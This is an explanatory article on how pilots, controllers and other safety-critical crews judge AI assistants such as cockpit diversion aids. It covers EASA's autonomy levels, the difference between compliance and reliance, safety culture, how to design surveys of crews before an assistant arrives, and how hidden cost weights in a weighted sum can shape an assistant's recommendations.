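# How crews and operators judge AI assistants in safety-critical work

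## What AI assistants do in cockpits and control rooms, and what trusting one means

AI assistants in safety-critical work are machine-learning systems that advise, warn or inform the crew running a hazardous operation, or carry out tasks for them. The crew may be pilots, air traffic controllers, nurses, ships' officers or control-room operators. For example, COMBI, a cockpit prototype, proposes an airport to divert to when the weather worsens.

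Suppose thunderstorms shut both the destination and the alternate airport the pilots had planned on. Kirwan (2025), in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, puts the time two pilots may need to find another suitable airport at 12 to 15 minutes. They have to think about remaining fuel and runway length, but also about whether the airline has a maintenance or ground-handling contract there and how easily the passengers can travel on. COMBI offers up to three airports after less than a minute of calculation. The pilots pick one, and they can query the selection. (The comparison flatters COMBI somewhat, since the minute leaves out the time the crew then spends checking the answer.)

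Before they turn the aircraft, the pilots have four things to decide:

- **Is it right?** The runway may be wet, or the forecast an hour old.
- **Can I check it?** Checking takes time, and saving time was the point of the assistant.
- **Whom does it serve?** A long runway protects the people on board. A ground-handling contract mostly saves the airline money. Both feed into the same proposal.
- **What happens to me if I refuse?** Kirwan (2024), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture*, describes a double bind. After an accident it is easy to blame the pilot who ignored the advice, and just as easy to blame the pilot who followed it.

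Better engineering can make an AI assistant's advice more accurate and easier to check. But whose interests the advice serves and what happens to workers who reject it depend largely on the employer, and accuracy figures don't measure either.

### What is in service and what is on trial

Air traffic management is further along than the cockpit in using AI. *Key takeaways from FLY AI 2026 event at Innovation Hub of Eurocontrol* (Corry, 2026) describes a November 2026 event hosted by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, where Austria's air traffic control provider and several other organisations compared lessons from moving AI out of simulation and into live operations. Many of the tools shown were forecasting tools, which predict delays or balance the number of flights against airspace capacity. Assistants for individual controllers were shown as demonstrations. One transcribes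 the pilot's readback (the spoken repetition of an instruction) and flags errors in it.

Cockpit assistants are mostly at the simulator stage. COMBI comes from HAIKU, an EU-funded project with 15 partners and six prototype assistants, according to CORDIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*. Dos Reis, Hentati and colleagues (2024) presented the diversion concept as ongoing work. Another HAIKU prototype, FOCUS, helps a lone pilot who has been startled by something such as a lightning strike. It detects the startle from breathing, heart rate and skin conductance, compares where the pilot is looking with where they should be looking, and highlights the instrument that matters. Kirwan (2025) reports two simulations in which it helped airline pilots regain control of the situation quickly. The German Aerospace Centre (DLR) has a diversion app that ranks airports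 by a fixed formula, which González Cabeza, Petersen and colleagues (2025) tested with 14 pilots in *DLR Project NICo*. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes a simulator trial of a broader assistant, from the JARVIS project, with 21 pilots.

The aviation industry is clearly interested in AI assistants. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a decision aid for flight crews was among the ten finalists in a competition the European regulator held in September. Airbus signed an agreement with the French AI firm Mistral in May, and Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* (2026) lists documentation and pilot assistance as the first intended uses. But trials with pilots have so far taken place in simulators, where nobody risks losing a licence by refusing the advice. These trials can show whether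 pilots find an assistant useful, but they are a much weaker guide to what pilots will do when an employer is watching.

Hospitals have gone further with live use. TREWS, a warning system from Johns Hopkins University, reads patients' electronic records and alerts clinicians to possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied its use with about 590,000 patients at five hospitals. Patients with sepsis died less often if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, but the study was not randomised and the two groups may have differed in other ways. At sea, the company Orca AI sells merchant fleets a lookout system that uses ordinary and thermal cameras to spot other vessels and warn the officer on watch. Nuclear operators have been more cautious. At Diablo Canyon in California, the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, has introduced a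 generative-AI tool that searches plant documents. The tool barely counts as an assistant, because it doesn't advise anyone on running the reactor.

### Who decides: EASA's levels and rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems by how much authority they take from the person using them. Its March 2024 concept paper has three levels, each split in two. The examples in the table are HAIKU prototypes, with Kirwan's ratings. They include ISA, a control tower assistant that works out the order in which aircraft use a single runway.

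| Level | EASA's description | Who decides and acts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | The person does both, with support from the system | Analysis of airport incident data (1A/1B) |
| 1B | Cognitive assistance | The person does both; the system helps to select decisions and actions | FOCUS |
| 2A | Cooperation | The system can act within a fixed division of tasks; the person can always override | ISA |
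| 2B | Collaboration | Person and system pursue a shared goal and can re-divide tasks as they go; the person can always override | COMBI (2A/2B) |
| 3A | Advanced automation with a human safeguard | The system does both; a person monitors remotely | Control of drone and air-taxi traffic |
| 3B | Advanced automation without supervision | The system does both, alone | None |

In a later summary for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) adds a Level 0 for background analysis that has no link to anyone's decisions.

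Levels 1 and 2 differ in who carries out the decision. At Level 1 the person takes every action. ISA is at Level 2 because it will implement a new runway sequence if the controller does nothing for a short time. COMBI is harder to place. It proposes and the pilots choose, which on that test alone looks like 1B, but Kirwan rates it higher because the pilots and the assistant negotiate over the answer. Such borderline cases matter commercially because more autonomous systems will probably take more effort to certify, and Kirwan (2024) warns that developers may therefore be inclined to rate their own products low.

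Kirwan sees the step from 2A to 2B as the critical one for safety culture, because crews might from then on see safety as the machine's job. As of 2025, no AI system in civil aviation negotiated with its users, changed priorities and started tasks on its own initiative. Pilots may not want such a system. In one HAIKU study that aimed at 2B, the pilots helping with the design preferred 1B and 2A and thought they were enough.

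A level does not indicate whose goals the advice serves. Two diversion assistants could both be classed as 1B even if one gives passenger connections no weight and the other gives them a great deal.

EASA's rules are unfinished. The agency published its first regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, partly to bring aviation into line with the EU's AI Act. It sets general standards for AI assurance (evidence that a system does its job reliably), human factors and ethics, and it covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would add the general framework to the rules for each branch of aviation, but it had not appeared when Ryan wrote. In June 2026,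 EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which covers Level 3 and was open for comment until 12 August.

An airline planning a cockpit assistant in late 2026 has detailed guidance from EASA but no finished AI rules for its own domain. In the 2024 guidance, EASA said it would at first keep machine learning out of components at the two most demanding design-assurance levels, which cover functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

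### Trust, compliance and reliance

Most researchers on automation define trust as a person's belief that the assistant will help them reach their goals when they are uncertain and have something to lose. The definition goes back to John Lee and Katrina See's review *Trust in Automation* (2004). It requires both uncertainty and a stake, so a pilot on a clear day with full tanks doesn't need to trust COMBI. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the assistant can and cannot do, and a crew can trust an assistant too much or too little.

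Trust is a belief, so we can observe it only indirectly, through behaviour. That behaviour can be compliance, which means acting on the assistant's advice or warnings, or reliance, which means assuming all is well when it gives no warning or when nobody has checked its work. Joachim Meyer, a human-factors researcher, drew this distinction in work on warning systems in the early 2000s.

An example with invented numbers shows how compliance and reliance can differ. A ship meets ten dangerous approaches in a month. On a sensitive setting, its collision-warning assistant gives 100 warnings, which include all ten dangers. Because nine in ten warnings are needless, the officers learn to react slowly to them, which is low compliance. But the assistant has never missed a danger, so they also learn to relax when it is quiet, which is high reliance. The company then makes the assistant less sensitive.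 In another month with ten dangerous approaches, it gives ten warnings, eight of them real, and misses two dangers. An officer who understands the change will act on a warning at once and keep a sharp lookout between warnings, which is high compliance and low reliance. A single score for how much the officers trust the assistant would not show this difference in either month.

In practice, compliance and reliance are not fully independent. In an experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), false alarms reduced both, while misses seemed to reduce only reliance.

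Neither behaviour is a safe measure of trust. Crews who worry about blame may simply agree with the AI whenever a situation is unclear, Kirwan (2024) suggests, and from outside that would look like confidence. ISA raises a similar difficulty. A controller who studied the new sequence and approved of it, and a controller who never noticed it, both did nothing, and a log of accepted sequences would look the same for both. (Working by the company's written rules, or procedure-following, is a separate matter again. A pilot can follow every procedure and still reject the assistant's advice.)

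### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See sorted what people base their trust on into three kinds of information.

*Performance* is the assistant's record and reliability in the situations the crew meets. *Process* is how it works and whether its method suits the task. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether it is now doing the job they had in mind.

They related these to an older account of trust between people. Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), argued that we judge another person on ability (competence in the matter at hand), integrity (keeping to principles we find acceptable) and benevolence (wishing us well apart from any personal gain). Performance corresponds to ability, process to integrity and purpose to benevolence.

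The last pairing is the loosest, because a machine doesn't wish anyone well, but it is the most important for a workplace. If a pilot asks whether COMBI is on the crew's side, the answer has to be about the people who chose its criteria, bought it and decided what happens to its data. Perceived purpose, what a crew believes the assistant is there to achieve, is therefore largely a judgement about management. That judgement can be wrong. For example, pilots may conclude that the assistant exists to save money on hotel rooms when the airline included passenger connections only to choose between equally safe airports.

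How much weight people give each basis depends on what they can find out. A nurse who sees several sepsis alerts in a week soon has a view of their performance. Diversions are rare, so a pilot could fly with a diversion assistant for a long time and hardly see it tested. The pilot will have to judge it more by its process and purpose.

Process is difficult for a different reason. Kirwan (2025) argues that no amount of theoretical training will let pilots follow a complex AI system's reasoning unless the system also explains itself in terms they can use. There is some evidence that pilots want such explanations. Those in the DLR trial thought it important to understand how the app ranked the airports, though González Cabeza and colleagues say their sample of 14 volunteers is too small to generalise from. In a larger study, *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), 32 professional pilots made a series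 of diversion decisions with AI recommendations, with continuous AI support during their own decision-making, with both, or with neither. Pilots accepted continuous support better, and it helped them think beyond the limits of the system. They also decided faster when they had both. This may be because people find it easier to check an answer they have been working towards themselves.

Regulators give purpose the least attention. EASA's paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities suggests questions for anyone who proposes an AI system, including what task it supports, what it should not do and whether the human role is realistic. The list does not include how the system weighs safety against cost.

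### Safety culture and the need for voluntary reports

Crews judge an assistant's purpose against what they already think of their employer, a background that safety researchers describe in terms of safety culture and safety climate. Safety culture is an organisation's lasting shared values and habits that bear on safety. Safety climate is how much staff think, at a given time, that management puts safety first. Climate can shift within months, while culture is slow to change, and Kirwan (2024) compares climate to a mood and culture to a personality. The term safety culture dates from the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. European air traffic control took it up in earnest only after the runway collision at Milan Linate in 2001 and the mid-air collision over Überlingen in 2002.

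Just culture is the narrower rule that an organisation doesn't punish honest mistakes but does punish gross negligence and wilful violations. The European definition protects staff whose actions are "commensurate with their experience and training". That wording matters for AI because an employer that never taught its controllers how an assistant fails will struggle to blame them for being misled by its errors.

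High-hazard industries need this rule because they have so few accidents to learn from. When Kirwan wrote in 2024, commercial aircraft registered in the EU had gone seven years without a major accident. The warnings come from small events, such as a misheard clearance or a wrong entry that somebody caught in time. Often the organisation can't find out that these happened, or why, unless the people involved report them. The United States therefore set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which promises pilots who report their mistakes immunity from prosecution, with a few exceptions. Kirwan (2025) calls it a "constant wellspring" of information about what was not working in the cockpit or on the ground.

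An AI assistant could make it riskier for pilots to write honest reports. Kirwan (2024) imagines a pilot stating that they had considered the AI's advice might be correct but preferred their own experience. That statement would teach a safety department a lot, but a lawyer could also use it in court, so pilots might leave such statements out or stop reporting. So far this is a forecast from an exercise in which three experts worked through a safety culture questionnaire and asked how assistants might change the answers. It is not based on counts of reports before and after an assistant was introduced.

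### The order of the tasks

An operator who brings in an assistant has to survey the crew first, because nobody can measure their prior beliefs later. Management then decides what the assistant is for, and after that what it records and who may see the records, since crews will read the recording rules as evidence of the purpose. Next, trials and training show crews how far the assistant deserves their trust. Management uses the results when it sets alert thresholds and the rules for following or overriding advice. Once the assistant is in daily use, management needs to check periodically whether crews still believe its safety commitments, and it needs a plan, agreed in advance, in case the assistant fails or crews stop trusting it.

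## Surveying crews before an assistant arrives

Without a survey from before an assistant is installed, an airline can't tell whether a problem it finds afterward is new. Suppose that six months after an airline installs a diversion assistant, 45% of its pilots agree that management puts safety first. That is a new problem if 65% agreed before the installation, but if the figure was already 45%, the assistant may have done no harm.

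A before-and-after comparison can still mislead, because other things happen in six months, such as a pay dispute or an accident at another airline. Surveying a second group of pilots who get the assistant later helps separate the effects of those events from the effect of the assistant. Suppose agreement fell from 65% to 45% on the fleet with the assistant, and from 63% to 50% on a fleet still waiting for it. Then something other than the assistant probably accounts for about 13 of the 20 points. This works only if both fleets answered the first survey, so the airline has to decide the order of installation before it sends out that survey.

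Pilots start to form a view of an assistant when they first hear about it, which may be long before they see it. The airline should therefore ask about management and safety reporting before it announces the assistant. Questions about the assistant itself should come after the airline can describe it but before anyone has used it. The airline should also keep its counts of voluntary safety reports from the previous year, because what people say about their willingness to report is a weak substitute for the reports themselves.

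Miller, Holley and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in AI in Commercial Aviation Maintenance*, surveyed aircraft maintainers about their trust in AI decision tools they had newly adopted. A survey taken after adoption can measure how much maintainers trust the tools at that point, but on its own it can't show whether using them raised or lowered that trust.

### Whom to ask and what to promise them

The survey should go to everyone who will work with the assistant and to the comparison group, with enough background questions to tell the groups apart. For a diversion assistant, the survey should probably also go to the dispatchers on the ground, whose advice to the pilots the assistant may replace.

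A low response rate can make the result almost meaningless. Suppose 120 of an airline's 400 pilots reply, and 72 of them say they would welcome the assistant (again, invented numbers). That is 60% of the replies, but the true figure for all 400 pilots could be anywhere from 18%, if everyone who didn't reply is opposed, to 88%, if they are all in favour. It is unlikely to be at either extreme, but more replies from pilots who readily answer surveys won't show where it lies. The airline has to follow up with those who didn't reply, or at least check whether they are concentrated at one base or in one rank.

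Unions can help distribute surveys. The European Transport Workers' Federation (ETF) passed a worker survey on employment conditions and safety to its affiliates across Europe, according to its *EASA report highlights fatigue and communication issues as key aviation safety concerns* (2026). Pilots may trust a link from their union more than one from their employer, but union members, especially active ones, may then be over-represented.

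The operator then has to choose between an anonymous survey, in which nobody can link an answer to a name, and a confidential one, in which somebody can but promises not to reveal the name. EASA described its survey of safety-critical staff about their working conditions as confidential, and added that the aim was not to assess any individual or company.

Anonymity makes candid answers more likely, but it makes changes harder to measure precisely. With 100 anonymous replies before the assistant arrives and 100 after, the margin of error on a change in a percentage near 50 is about 14 points, so a fall of 10 points could easily be chance. If the operator can link each pilot's two answers, the margin usually shrinks, because lasting differences between pilots drop out of the comparison. As a compromise, each pilot can make up a code from facts the employer doesn't hold, and a university can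 keep the data. Under either arrangement, details about small groups may identify individuals. At a base with six captains, "female, over 50, captain" may describe only one person, so the operator should agree in advance on a minimum group size for any published result.

For a first survey about a contested assistant, anonymity is usually the better choice. A precise measurement of guarded answers isn't worth much.

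### EASA's eight scenarios

The next choice is between attitude scales and concrete scenarios. On an attitude scale, people rate how far they agree with general statements, such as "I trust AI". The scale is short and easy to repeat. In a scenario question, people say how they would feel about a particular system in a particular situation. This is closer to the job, but the answers depend on details of the story.

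EASA ran the largest exercise of the second kind in European aviation. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports answers from 231 aviation professionals to eight invented cases. EASA sent the questionnaire to its AI community and shared it widely online. The survey was open for three weeks and closed in January 2024. Respondents had to be aviation professionals who worked with AI or were affected by it. About 81% were men, 78% had more than ten years' experience, and 76% worked directly with AI systems. About 80% worked in technical areas of the industry and 17% in national aviation authorities. The report doesn't give the number of pilots or controllers.

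For each case, respondents rated their comfort, trust and acceptance from 1 to 7. The wording of the trust question changed from case to case, so the table includes the subject of each question. The last column gives the share who scored acceptance at 1, 2 or 3, which EASA counts as rejection.

| Scenario | Trust in what? | Comfort | Trust | Acceptance | Mean | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
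| AI on the ground monitors a lone pilot's body for signs of workload | Data stay private | 4.22 | 3.86 | 4.47 | 4.18 | 35% |
| Cockpit assistant starts a go-around (breaks off a landing) by itself; the pilot can override it | As safe as manual flying | 4.63 | 4.50 | 4.27 | 4.46 | 34% |
| AI inspects an airframe; an engineer signs it off | Output is sound enough to decide on | 4.63 | 4.19 | 4.28 | 4.36 | 35% |
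| AI allocates airport gates, with some bias between airlines | Fair allocation | 5.17 | 4.67 | 4.82 | 4.88 | 24% |
| AI draws up crew rosters from personal data | It recognises personal constraints | 4.82 | 4.68 | 4.20 | 4.56 | 38% |
| AI listens for misunderstandings on the radio, and interrupts some voices more than others | Data stay private and aren't misused | 4.89 | 4.11 | 4.30 | 4.43 | 29% |
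| Controllers must take over after a cyberattack disables the AI | Own skills without the AI | 3.52 | 3.69 | 3.65 | 3.62 | 49% |
| AI controls a sector of airspace alongside a human planner | As safe as a human controller | 4.78 | 4.59 | 4.78 | 4.71 | 20% |

The average across all eight is 4.4, which combines comfort, trust and acceptance. In its press release, EASA (2025) presented this as the average level of acceptance and as a sign of "cautious optimism", but acceptance alone averaged 4.34. The neutral point of a 1-to-7 scale is 4 (the report puts it at 3.5), so respondents were only slightly positive.

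Respondents also disagreed more than the averages show. On the automatic go-around, 26 of the 188 people who answered the acceptance question would not accept it at all and 24 would accept it fully, with the rest spread between them. An airline that read the average of 4.27 as mild indifference would miss the strong views at both ends.

EASA's other main finding is that two thirds of respondents rejected at least one scenario, though the report's own count is 171 out of 231, or 74%. The figure is hard to interpret because the cyberattack scenario doesn't measure the same thing as the other seven. Its acceptance question was about being ready to work without the AI, and 101 people gave a low score. Someone who welcomed every AI system in the survey but doubted that they still had the skills to work without AI would count as having rejected a scenario. Without the cyberattack scenario, the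 overall average rises to about 4.5.

People who gave low acceptance scores could explain what would change their minds and what other ethical concerns they had. Berlenga sorted their comments into 2,395 points. About 30% were about the AI system itself, including its performance, its limits and the need for human oversight. Another 28% concerned its effects on people, such as blame, job loss and intrusion, while 11% concerned data and 6% safety. Many of the points about performance and oversight are also safety concerns, so the 6% figure doesn't mean that respondents cared little about safety. The percentages are shares of points rather than of people, and objectors made 14 points each on average, so a few people who made many points could have shifted them.

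In comments on the automatic go-around, respondents most often demanded human oversight, followed by clarity about who would answer for a bad decision. Maintenance staff would have to sign for an aircraft the AI had inspected, and several respondents asked what their signature would mean. One respondent wrote of the fear that, when sharing a sector with an AI controller, "any mistakes made by the automation would be made mine".

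Answers to a separate question show how widely respondents thought that would be unfair. The question described an AI controller whose failure had let two aircraft get too close. Only 13 of the 231 respondents would have held the human planner accountable, while 90 chose the air traffic organisation and 63 chose the authority that approved or oversaw the system. An operator could ask its own crews whom they think it would be fair to blame in a similar case, and whom they *expect* management to blame. The difference between the two answers would be a good measure of the double bind described earlier.

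It is unclear how far these figures apply to crews. Most respondents came through EASA's AI networks or an open link and worked with AI every day, so they were probably more favourable towards it than the average pilot. But angry opponents also have a reason to fill in an open survey, so the bias could run in either direction. The response rate cannot be calculated because nobody knows how many people saw the link.

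A second problem is that the scenarios asked respondents to imagine being a pilot, a controller, a maintenance engineer or a terminal manager, whatever their actual job. An engineer's guess about how it would feel to have an aircraft abandon a landing by itself isn't evidence of how pilots would feel. Respondents also had nothing at stake, so their answers don't measure trust as Lee and See defined it. The answers are now nearly three years old.

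The figures are therefore a poor benchmark. An airline whose pilots average 4.1 should not conclude that its pilots are more hostile than the industry. The scenarios are still worth reusing, with the operator's own assistant in place of EASA's invented ones. Varying one detail at random would be better still. For example, a randomly chosen half of the pilots could read that a diversion assistant takes ground-handling contracts into account, and the other half that it ignores them. Any sizeable difference in acceptance between the two halves would then come from that detail. EASA's cases differ in a dozen ways at once, so comparing their scores can't isolate a cause.

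Berlenga also announced a second survey, of the general public. Passengers' views may matter for an airline's marketing, but they can't replace a crew baseline, because passengers will never have to decide whether to override the assistant.

### What a general trust score leaves out

American researchers have relied more on attitude scales. Halawi, Miller and Holley (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, applied the technology acceptance model to US commercial aviation. In this model, people who find a technology useful and easy to use develop a better attitude to it, which makes them more likely to intend to use it. The results fitted the model on these points. Oddly, though, higher perceived usefulness went with lower trust in some cases.

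The finding is weak evidence that crews judge an assistant by its purpose. It would fit that idea if pilots distrust AI precisely because they think it is very useful to their employer, for example because it could replace a co-pilot.

One reason is statistical. Halawi and colleagues used path analysis, which estimates how strongly one set of answers goes with another while holding other answers constant, and this can make a positive relationship negative. In an invented example, 50 people like AI and 50 dislike it. Of those who like it, 40 find it useful and have an average trust score of 5.0, while the 10 who don't find it useful average 5.2. Of those who dislike it, 10 find it useful and average 3.0, while the 40 who don't average 3.2. Within each group, the people who find AI useful trust it slightly less. Yet across all 100 people, those who find it useful average 4.6 and the others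 only 3.6. An operator that saw only the comparison within groups might wrongly conclude that it should stop telling crews how useful the assistant is.

Path analysis also can't show which belief came first. People who distrust AI may have thought harder about what it could do. The negative result is a good reason to ask crews separately how useful the assistant would be to them and how useful it would be to the company, where most surveys ask a single question. If trust falls only as perceived usefulness to the company rises, the tempting explanation becomes more plausible.

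In a companion survey of 310 US aviation professionals, Halawi, Miller and Holley (2024) combined several questions into a trust score, compared it across demographic groups and tested whether the average differed from neutral. Such a score is easy to collect and can show whether one group is far more wary than another, but it leaves out much of what an operator needs to know.

A single score for attitudes to AI doesn't show which assistant people would accept. EASA's respondents were much more comfortable with AI that allocates gates than with AI that monitors a pilot's body. Nor does a single score separate a system's performance from the conduct of the people behind it. In EASA's radio scenario, comfort with the AI listening in averaged 4.89, but trust that nobody would misuse the data averaged 4.11. A controller could think the system is excellent and still not want the employer to have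 the recordings.

A general score isn't a sound basis for predicting behaviour either, because it can't distinguish compliance from reliance, for the reasons given earlier. The acceptance model tries to explain the intention to use AI, but that intention matters less in a cockpit than in a shop, because pilots can't turn down a diversion assistant the way consumers can choose not to buy a voice assistant. A pilot who dislikes the assistant can still follow its advice grudgingly, ignore it, or agree with it whenever refusing looks risky. The baseline should therefore ask about those choices directly, with questions such as "If it recommended an airport you thought second best, what would you do?"

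### Interviews alongside the questionnaire

Interviews can uncover the reasons behind questionnaire answers. They matter most for people in the middle of the scale, who may be the ones an operator is most likely to win over or lose. In EASA's radio scenario, 26% of those who answered the acceptance question chose "no opinion", but only people who rejected a scenario were asked the open questions, so the survey contains no reasons from the undecided.

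A dozen or two interviews across bases, ranks and levels of experience are probably enough to find the main concerns, though not to count how many people share them. Somebody outside the chain of command should conduct the interviews. A question about real events, such as "Tell me about the last time you ignored a warning", will usually get a more informative answer than a general one such as "Would you trust an AI?" If the operator prefers group discussions, captains and first officers may need separate ones, since few first officers will say in front of a captain that captains override warnings too readily.

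The best order is to hold a few interviews before writing the questionnaire, so that it uses the crew's own words, and the rest after the results are in, to find out what the puzzling ones mean.

### Asking about safety culture

None of these questions covers what crews already think of their employer. An aviation operator can measure that with an existing survey, the Eurocontrol Safety Culture Questionnaire. Eurocontrol developed it with the University of Aberdeen and LSE, tested it with four air traffic providers and introduced it more widely in 2005. According to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture*, 33 European states have used it, most of them more than once. Airlines and airports have used versions of it on a smaller scale.

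It has 48 statements in eight groups, or dimensions, and staff say how far they agree with each. One is "Voicing concerns about safety is encouraged". Some run the other way, such as "People who raise safety issues are seen as troublemakers", so agreeing with everything doesn't produce a perfect score. (A questionnaire that people fill in on a single day arguably captures safety climate more than culture.)

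The surveyors report the share of positive, neutral and negative answers to each statement, and then hold confidential workshops to find the reasons for the weak results. Neutral answers need particular care because they can mean that people are unsure, that the statement doesn't apply to their work, or that they would rather not say. Kirwan (2024) notes that some participants stay cautious even though the surveys are always anonymous.

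The main advantage of a standard questionnaire is that its wording has been tested over twenty years of use. An air traffic provider may also have earlier results of its own that extend the baseline. But the questionnaire has no questions about AI, so the operator has to add them, preferably at the end, where thinking about the assistant won't influence the answers about management.

### Which answers might an assistant change?

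In a 2024 study, Kirwan used this questionnaire to forecast how an advanced assistant would affect safety culture. Crews couldn't answer from experience because the assistants he was considering, at EASA's level 2B or above, didn't exist in aviation. Instead, three specialists in safety culture assessed the 48 statements. The most experienced, who had done more than 30 surveys, made the first assessment. The other two reviewed it independently, and then all three met to settle their differences. They rated the likely impact on each statement as high, medium or low, and gave each dimension an overall rating.

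| Dimension | Statements rated high | Medium | Low | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague commitment to safety | 3 | 0 | 0 | High |
| Risk handling | 3 | 0 | 0 | High |
| Just culture and reporting | 8 | 1 | 1 | High |
| Staff and equipment | 2 | 1 | 0 | Medium |
| Procedures and training | 2 | 3 | 0 | Medium |
| Communication and learning | 2 | 6 | 3 | Medium |
| Collaboration and involvement | 1 | 5 | 1 | Medium |
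| Management commitment to safety | 1 | 2 | 3 | Low |

A high rating means a large effect, good or bad. One highly rated statement is "I often have to take risks that make me feel uncomfortable about safety". The experts thought a cautious pilot could use the assistant's advice to justify the safer course, while a reckless one could keep questioning the assistant until it found a way round the rules. So the ratings can help an operator choose which answers to watch, but they don't predict which way the answers will change.

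The low rating for management commitment is the one most likely to mislead an operator. If low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, the six statements average about 1.7, which is closer to medium than to low. The experts rated one statement high, "My manager is committed to safety", because managers might come to see the assistant as easier to control than people, with a safety setting they can turn up or down. They rated two statements medium. One was about whether the organisation takes safety seriously, which the experts linked to what crews think the assistant is for. The other was about staff trust in management, but the experts commented only that operational managers might be reluctant to introduce assistants, which doesn't address staff trust.

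An operator should keep all six dimensions of the questionnaire. If it cut the "low impact" dimension, it would lose the questions it needs to find out whether the assistant has damaged belief in management's promises.

Kirwan calls the results speculative, and they come from only three experts, all of whom worked on AI teaming projects. Two of them started from the first one's assessment, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would have been. The forecasts also concern highly autonomous assistants, and many of the effects may be smaller for an assistant at level 1B.

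A follow-up planned for 2025 would have about 50 pilots and controllers work with the HAIKU prototypes in simulations, fill in the questionnaire afterwards and, if they wished, join interviews or focus groups. An operator choosing its baseline questions should look for their answers before relying on the experts' ratings. The answers would still be forecasts, since a simulator session can't change how an employer treats its staff, but they would come from people who had used an assistant and whose jobs it would affect.

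### Signs that the baseline has failed

Researchers can usually spot a weak baseline survey before the assistant arrives, while there is still time to repeat it. One sign is that hardly anyone from a particular base or rank replied. Another is a cluster of neutral answers on blame and reporting from people who gave clear answers about equipment and training. They probably have an opinion and don't want to write it down. Other signs are that crews sound much angrier in interviews than in the questionnaire, or ask in their comments who will read the replies.

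More reminders won't help with any of these. The operator can hand the survey to an outside body, drop background questions that might identify people, and agree with the union on who sees what. If crews still won't answer, the operator should record that as a finding and delay the announcement if it can. Crews who don't believe a promise about a questionnaire are unlikely to believe one about an assistant that records them at work.

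## Deciding what the assistant is for, and how crews judge the answer

Management should decide what an assistant is for before buying it, and write the answer down. On many days the safest diversion airport is also a cheap one, so an assistant built for safety will give the same advice as one built to save money. Management has to decide what the assistant should recommend when the safest airport is expensive, and a purpose like "to support safe and efficient operations" doesn't settle that.

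Crews will form their own view of what the assistant is for, whatever the document says. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture*, Kirwan made the testable prediction that they will watch an assistant's behaviour closely and judge whether it is there for safety or for something else, such as profit or the environment.

### What crews have to go on

Crews seldom see an assistant's code or the contract for it, so their most direct evidence of its priorities is what it recommends when two goals conflict. They may wait a long time to see such a conflict. When the safest airport is also the cheapest, crews can't tell which goal the assistant put first, even after a hundred such recommendations. But if it once recommends an option that looks second best for safety and best for the company, they will take that as strong evidence of its priorities, and the story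 will probably reach other crews sooner than any official memo would.

Crews can also ask who paid for an assistant. In 2025 American Airlines tried out software that plans flights around the cold, humid air where contrails form. Contrails are ice clouds left behind by jet exhaust, and some of them trap heat. In *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance*, Sankar, Dean and colleagues (2026) thank the International Council on Clean Transportation for a grant that helped start the trial. A dispatcher who looked this up would correctly conclude that the trial was about the climate. But funding is often a poorer guide. A safety manager may have to promise fuel savings to get the finance department to approve an assistant, and crews who hear only about the savings will wrongly conclude that its purpose is to save fuel.

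What management praises can mislead crews in the same way. Alaska Airlines uses a planning tool called Flyways, which proposes new routes around bad weather and congested airspace. The airline says the tool cuts fuel use by 3 to 5% on flights longer than four hours, and that it uses the tool to improve on-time arrivals. Avoiding a thunderstorm is a safety benefit, but the airline can't count the injuries it prevented the way it can count gallons of fuel. So a company may care a lot about safety and still talk mostly about fuel. Reporting how many flights went around storms, next to the fuel figure, would correct some of this imbalance.

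Then there are jobs. Kirwan (2024) notes that many people see strong commercial reasons to replace staff with AI, despite many assurances that it won't happen. Assurances cost nothing, so crews have good reason to discount them. Keeping the same number of people on shift for years after the assistant arrives does cost money, and a company that only wanted to save money wouldn't do it. Staffing is therefore better evidence of purpose than anything management can say at the launch, though it comes late. (What the assistant records about the crew is a further cue, which the next section covers.)

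### Two airports and one hidden number

Suppose an assistant has to choose between two airports, which it scores from 0 to 1 (all the numbers here are invented). Airport X scores 0.9 on safety margin and 0.4 on cost and passenger connections. Airport Y scores 0.7 on safety margin and 0.9 on cost and connections. The simplest method is a weighted sum. If safety has weight *w*, and cost and connections have the rest, the totals are:

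- X: 0.9*w* + 0.4(1 − *w*) = 0.4 + 0.5*w*
- Y: 0.7*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*) = 0.9 − 0.2*w*

The totals are equal when *w*, the weight on safety, is about 0.71. The assistant recommends X above that weight and Y below it. An airline that sets the weight at 0.7 therefore gets Y, even though it gives safety more than twice the weight of everything else and could honestly say that safety counts most.

The crew sees only "divert to Y". That advice fits any weight from 0 to 0.71, so it could come from an airline that ignores safety or from one that cares about it a great deal. It could also mean the forecast for X has just got worse. A suspicious pilot may assume the airline ignores safety, while a trusting pilot may assume Y is the safest airport available. The trusting pilot's mistake is probably more dangerous, because that pilot has no reason to check whether X would leave more margin.

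A weighted sum also lets a large enough saving make up for poor safety. Suppose Y closes, and the only alternative to X is airport Z, which scores 0.5 on safety and 1.0 on cost. With a weight of 0.55 on safety, Z beats X by 0.725 to 0.675. Management could prevent this by ruling out every airport below a safety minimum and comparing costs only among those that pass.

| Rule | X or Y? | X or Z? |
|---|---|---|
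| Weighted sum, 0.55 on safety | Y | Z |
| Weighted sum, 0.8 on safety | X | X |
| Safety minimum of 0.65, then lowest cost | Y | X |
| Safety minimum of 0.8, then lowest cost | X | X |
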